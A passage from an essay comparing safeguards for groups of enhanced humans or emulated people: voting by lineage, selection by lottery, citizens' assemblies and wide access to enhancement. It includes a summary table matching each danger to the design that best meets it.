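Five lineages are safer than one if harm requires a majority of them to diverge, but more dangerous if one is enough. Going from five to nine makes a vote almost no safer, and makes it more likely than not that at least one lineage diverges. These odds depend heavily on the software. If it accounts for 5 of the 10 points, a majority of the five lineages diverges 5.1% of the time, and at least one diverges 28% of the time.

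These figures do not include the risk that a single copy drifts on its own. That risk depends on the total number of copies, so dividing them among five people does not reduce it. Dividing them might make drift easier to detect, however, because a copy of a different person is less likely to find the drifting copy's reasons convincing.

The sponsors would have to count votes by lineage rather than by copy. Otherwise a lineage that diverged could win by making more copies of itself, and one that started with 600 of the thousand workers could outvote the other four together from the beginning.

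Competition between lineages is another danger. Shulman expects that in an unregulated market, a lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the others for computers until the others could no longer afford to run. To survive, lineages might have to adopt alterations that made emulations more productive, even if the same alterations made them more likely to go mad or change their values. A research programme can avoid most of this by giving each lineage a fixed share of the hardware, but it would be harder to avoid between rival companies or states.

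Nobody seems to have proposed mixing lineages to protect against value divergence. The closest proposal is Shulman's joint inspection teams, in which lineages that govern rival states watch each other. If Hanson is right that contracts can substitute for shared values, five lineages could cooperate reasonably well. Hanson also expects all the workers who do one range of tasks to be copies of the same intensively trained emulation.

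Assigning each field to a single lineage would be efficient but would remove much of the protection that comes from lineages being able to overrule one another. If one lineage does all the computer security and another does all the biology, nobody else is competent to overrule either in its own field. A meaningful vote requires at least three lineages that understand the question, and training three takes more resources than training one.

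### Selection by lot

A lottery takes the choice of members away from the sponsors. Mehlman (1999), in *How Will We Regulate Genetic Enhancement*, recommended a national lottery together with self-regulation, licensing and government limits on access and use. Fox (2007), in *Luck, Genes, and Equality*, analysed a genetic lottery and a decent minimum for everyone as ways for an egalitarian society to allocate genetic advantages.

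A lottery could make a group safer as well as fairer, because it doesn't favour any kind of person. In the earlier example of a flawed selection test, people who behave well mainly because they need approval were 10% of applicants but 25% of those chosen. A lottery among the applicants would have kept them at 10%. The chance that they form a majority in a group of five would then fall from about 10% to 0.9%.

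But a lottery also discards good information. It would admit people of ordinary ability and people whom a working test would have screened out. If a treatment for adults adds three standard deviations, the average winner of a national lottery would end up three above the mean, far short of Benson-Tilsen's target of seven. Sponsors could instead draw lots among everyone who passes a modest test for the shared minimum. That test may still be biased, but probably less so than a contest for the five highest scores.

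Citizens' assemblies are the best evidence on what a random draw achieves in practice. In an assembly, randomly selected members of the public discuss an issue and recommend policies. Ireland has held assemblies on subjects including abortion and same-sex marriage. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers post invitations to a large random sample, then draw the members from those who volunteer.

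The volunteers are usually highly self-selected in both demographics and ideology, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). Organisers correct for this with quotas, which make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being chosen. As *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains, algorithms can only make the chances as equal as the quotas allow.

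Unequal chances of selection also give volunteers a reason to lie. Suppose half the public is wary of enhancement, but only 200 of 1,000 volunteers are. If the sponsors want 50 wary members and 50 enthusiasts, a wary volunteer has a 25% chance and an enthusiast about 6%. An enthusiast can quadruple her chance by claiming to have doubts, and the sponsors cannot tell from a form whether she is telling the truth.

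Quotas also balance only the characteristics that organisers list. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) therefore examines which characteristics the public cares about. In one of its two UK surveys, 1,151 people chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. The candidates differed in seven common attributes, such as age, education and region, and in either party or concern about the climate. Sponsors of enhancement would have a harder list to write, because they would most want to balance whatever makes people likely to diverge, and nobody knows what that is.

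Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, question whether these assemblies typically represent the population. They point to small samples, the effects of group discussion, biased population lists and the low share of people who accept an invitation. An enhancement programme would probably be smaller than an assembly and require far more of its members. A fair draw of twenty people has a 12% chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by a tenth of the public.

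Some practitioners answer that an assembly can make up for its small size by requiring 80% support for any proposal, an idea Spada and Peixoto call intriguing in *How representative is it really?*. If the public is evenly split, a random group of twenty has at least sixteen supporters only 0.6% of the time, so a proposal is unlikely to pass just because of who was selected. But that figure describes the opinions people bring with them, and discussion can move the whole group the same way. The rule also lets any five of the twenty block a proposal, which matters if some of them have diverged.

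A lottery might at least persuade the public to accept the group. In a survey experiment with 1,308 people, Germann (*Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*) found that involving a randomly selected panel could make a decision process seem substantially more legitimate. But even a minor bias in the panel's make-up greatly reduced the gain, and a larger one could remove it. An enhanced panel would be biased in an unusual way, since every member would be far cleverer than the people she was supposed to represent.

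### Wide access instead of a chosen few

The last design makes enhancement widely available instead of choosing members. It addresses Benson-Tilsen's fear that a small group could capture the technology or drift morally. He argues that the moral majority would also become more capable and could keep restraining the people who deviate. He gives the example of AI researchers who dismiss warnings because they think they understand the technology better than their critics do. They would find it harder to dismiss the warnings if a great many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed told them to stop.

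Benson-Tilsen also considers restricting access largely infeasible and ethically fraught, and expects that keeping an effective method from the public would cause justified conflict. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce disease risk, so society has a strong interest in fair access to the same technology.

Mehlman also fears that enhancement could create a privileged few. He thinks unregulated access based on wealth could destroy liberal democracy, partly by ending the belief in equal opportunity. The philosopher Ronald Lindsay had replied that a genetic aristocracy would not seize power overnight. Mehlman answers that a slow takeover might be worse, because people might not notice it until it was complete. But he calls free enhancement for everyone prohibitively expensive, so wide access could begin as access for the rich.

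The main objection to wide access is that it also gives the worst users more power. Benson-Tilsen concedes that people hurt one another, sell cigarettes and build dangerous AI, and that enhancement would let them do more of this. He replies that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm. A surgeon needs more knowledge to help someone with a knife than an attacker needs to hurt them, so extra intelligence should help people with good aims more than people with bad ones.

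That reply is reasonable for most activities but weaker for the rarest and most destructive ones. Some people would like to kill on a huge scale but cannot, because they are unable to design a weapon. Suppose one person in 100,000 is like this. A random group of twenty would have a 0.02% chance of including one, while a million enhanced people would include about ten. Even if the majority stopped each of the ten with 99% reliability, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded.

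A larger enhanced group is safer, however, against an attempt to seize power. Twenty conspirators who are the only enhanced people in the world have no equals outside their group. Among a million enhanced people, they would face 999,980 others who could understand the plot and organise against it.

An enhanced majority also couldn't restrain anyone until it existed. Benson-Tilsen notes that most people now alive would get little enhancement, so policymakers might fall behind enhanced researchers who wanted to evade their rules, much as tax authorities fall behind evaders. Even if every child born from now on were enhanced and births stayed steady, enhanced people would take about fifty years to become a majority of adults. Until then, only a minority would have the enhancement, which is the situation he warns about.

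A reader who commented on his essay also points out that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risks of AI. So intelligence alone may not make a majority notice a danger or care about it. With wide access, a treatment's harmful effects could also spread through the whole of society. If most people bought the same treatment and it weakened their concern for others, the majority would end up restraining those who had not changed.

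### Which design meets which danger

Sponsors can combine most of these designs, for example by drawing lots among people who meet the same minimum standard and then dividing those chosen among three treatments. Wide access is the exception, because a programme open to everyone cannot choose its members.

| Main danger | Design that best meets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One member does irreversible harm alone | Shared minimum | Candidates may fake the test, or change afterwards |
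| Differing values lead to a fight | Shared minimum, especially honesty | Members must know that the others are honest |
| A side effect changes everyone | Three or more treatments | More chances that somebody changes |
| Colleagues adopt the same mistaken view | Separate institutions | Much slower research |
| Every copy of one emulated person has the same flaw | Several lineages, voting by lineage | One diverged lineage may be enough to do harm |
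| Sponsors choose people who share a hidden weakness | Lottery among those who meet the minimum | Lower ability, and volunteers who are not typical |
| A small enhanced group takes power | Wide access | It also empowers the most dangerous users |
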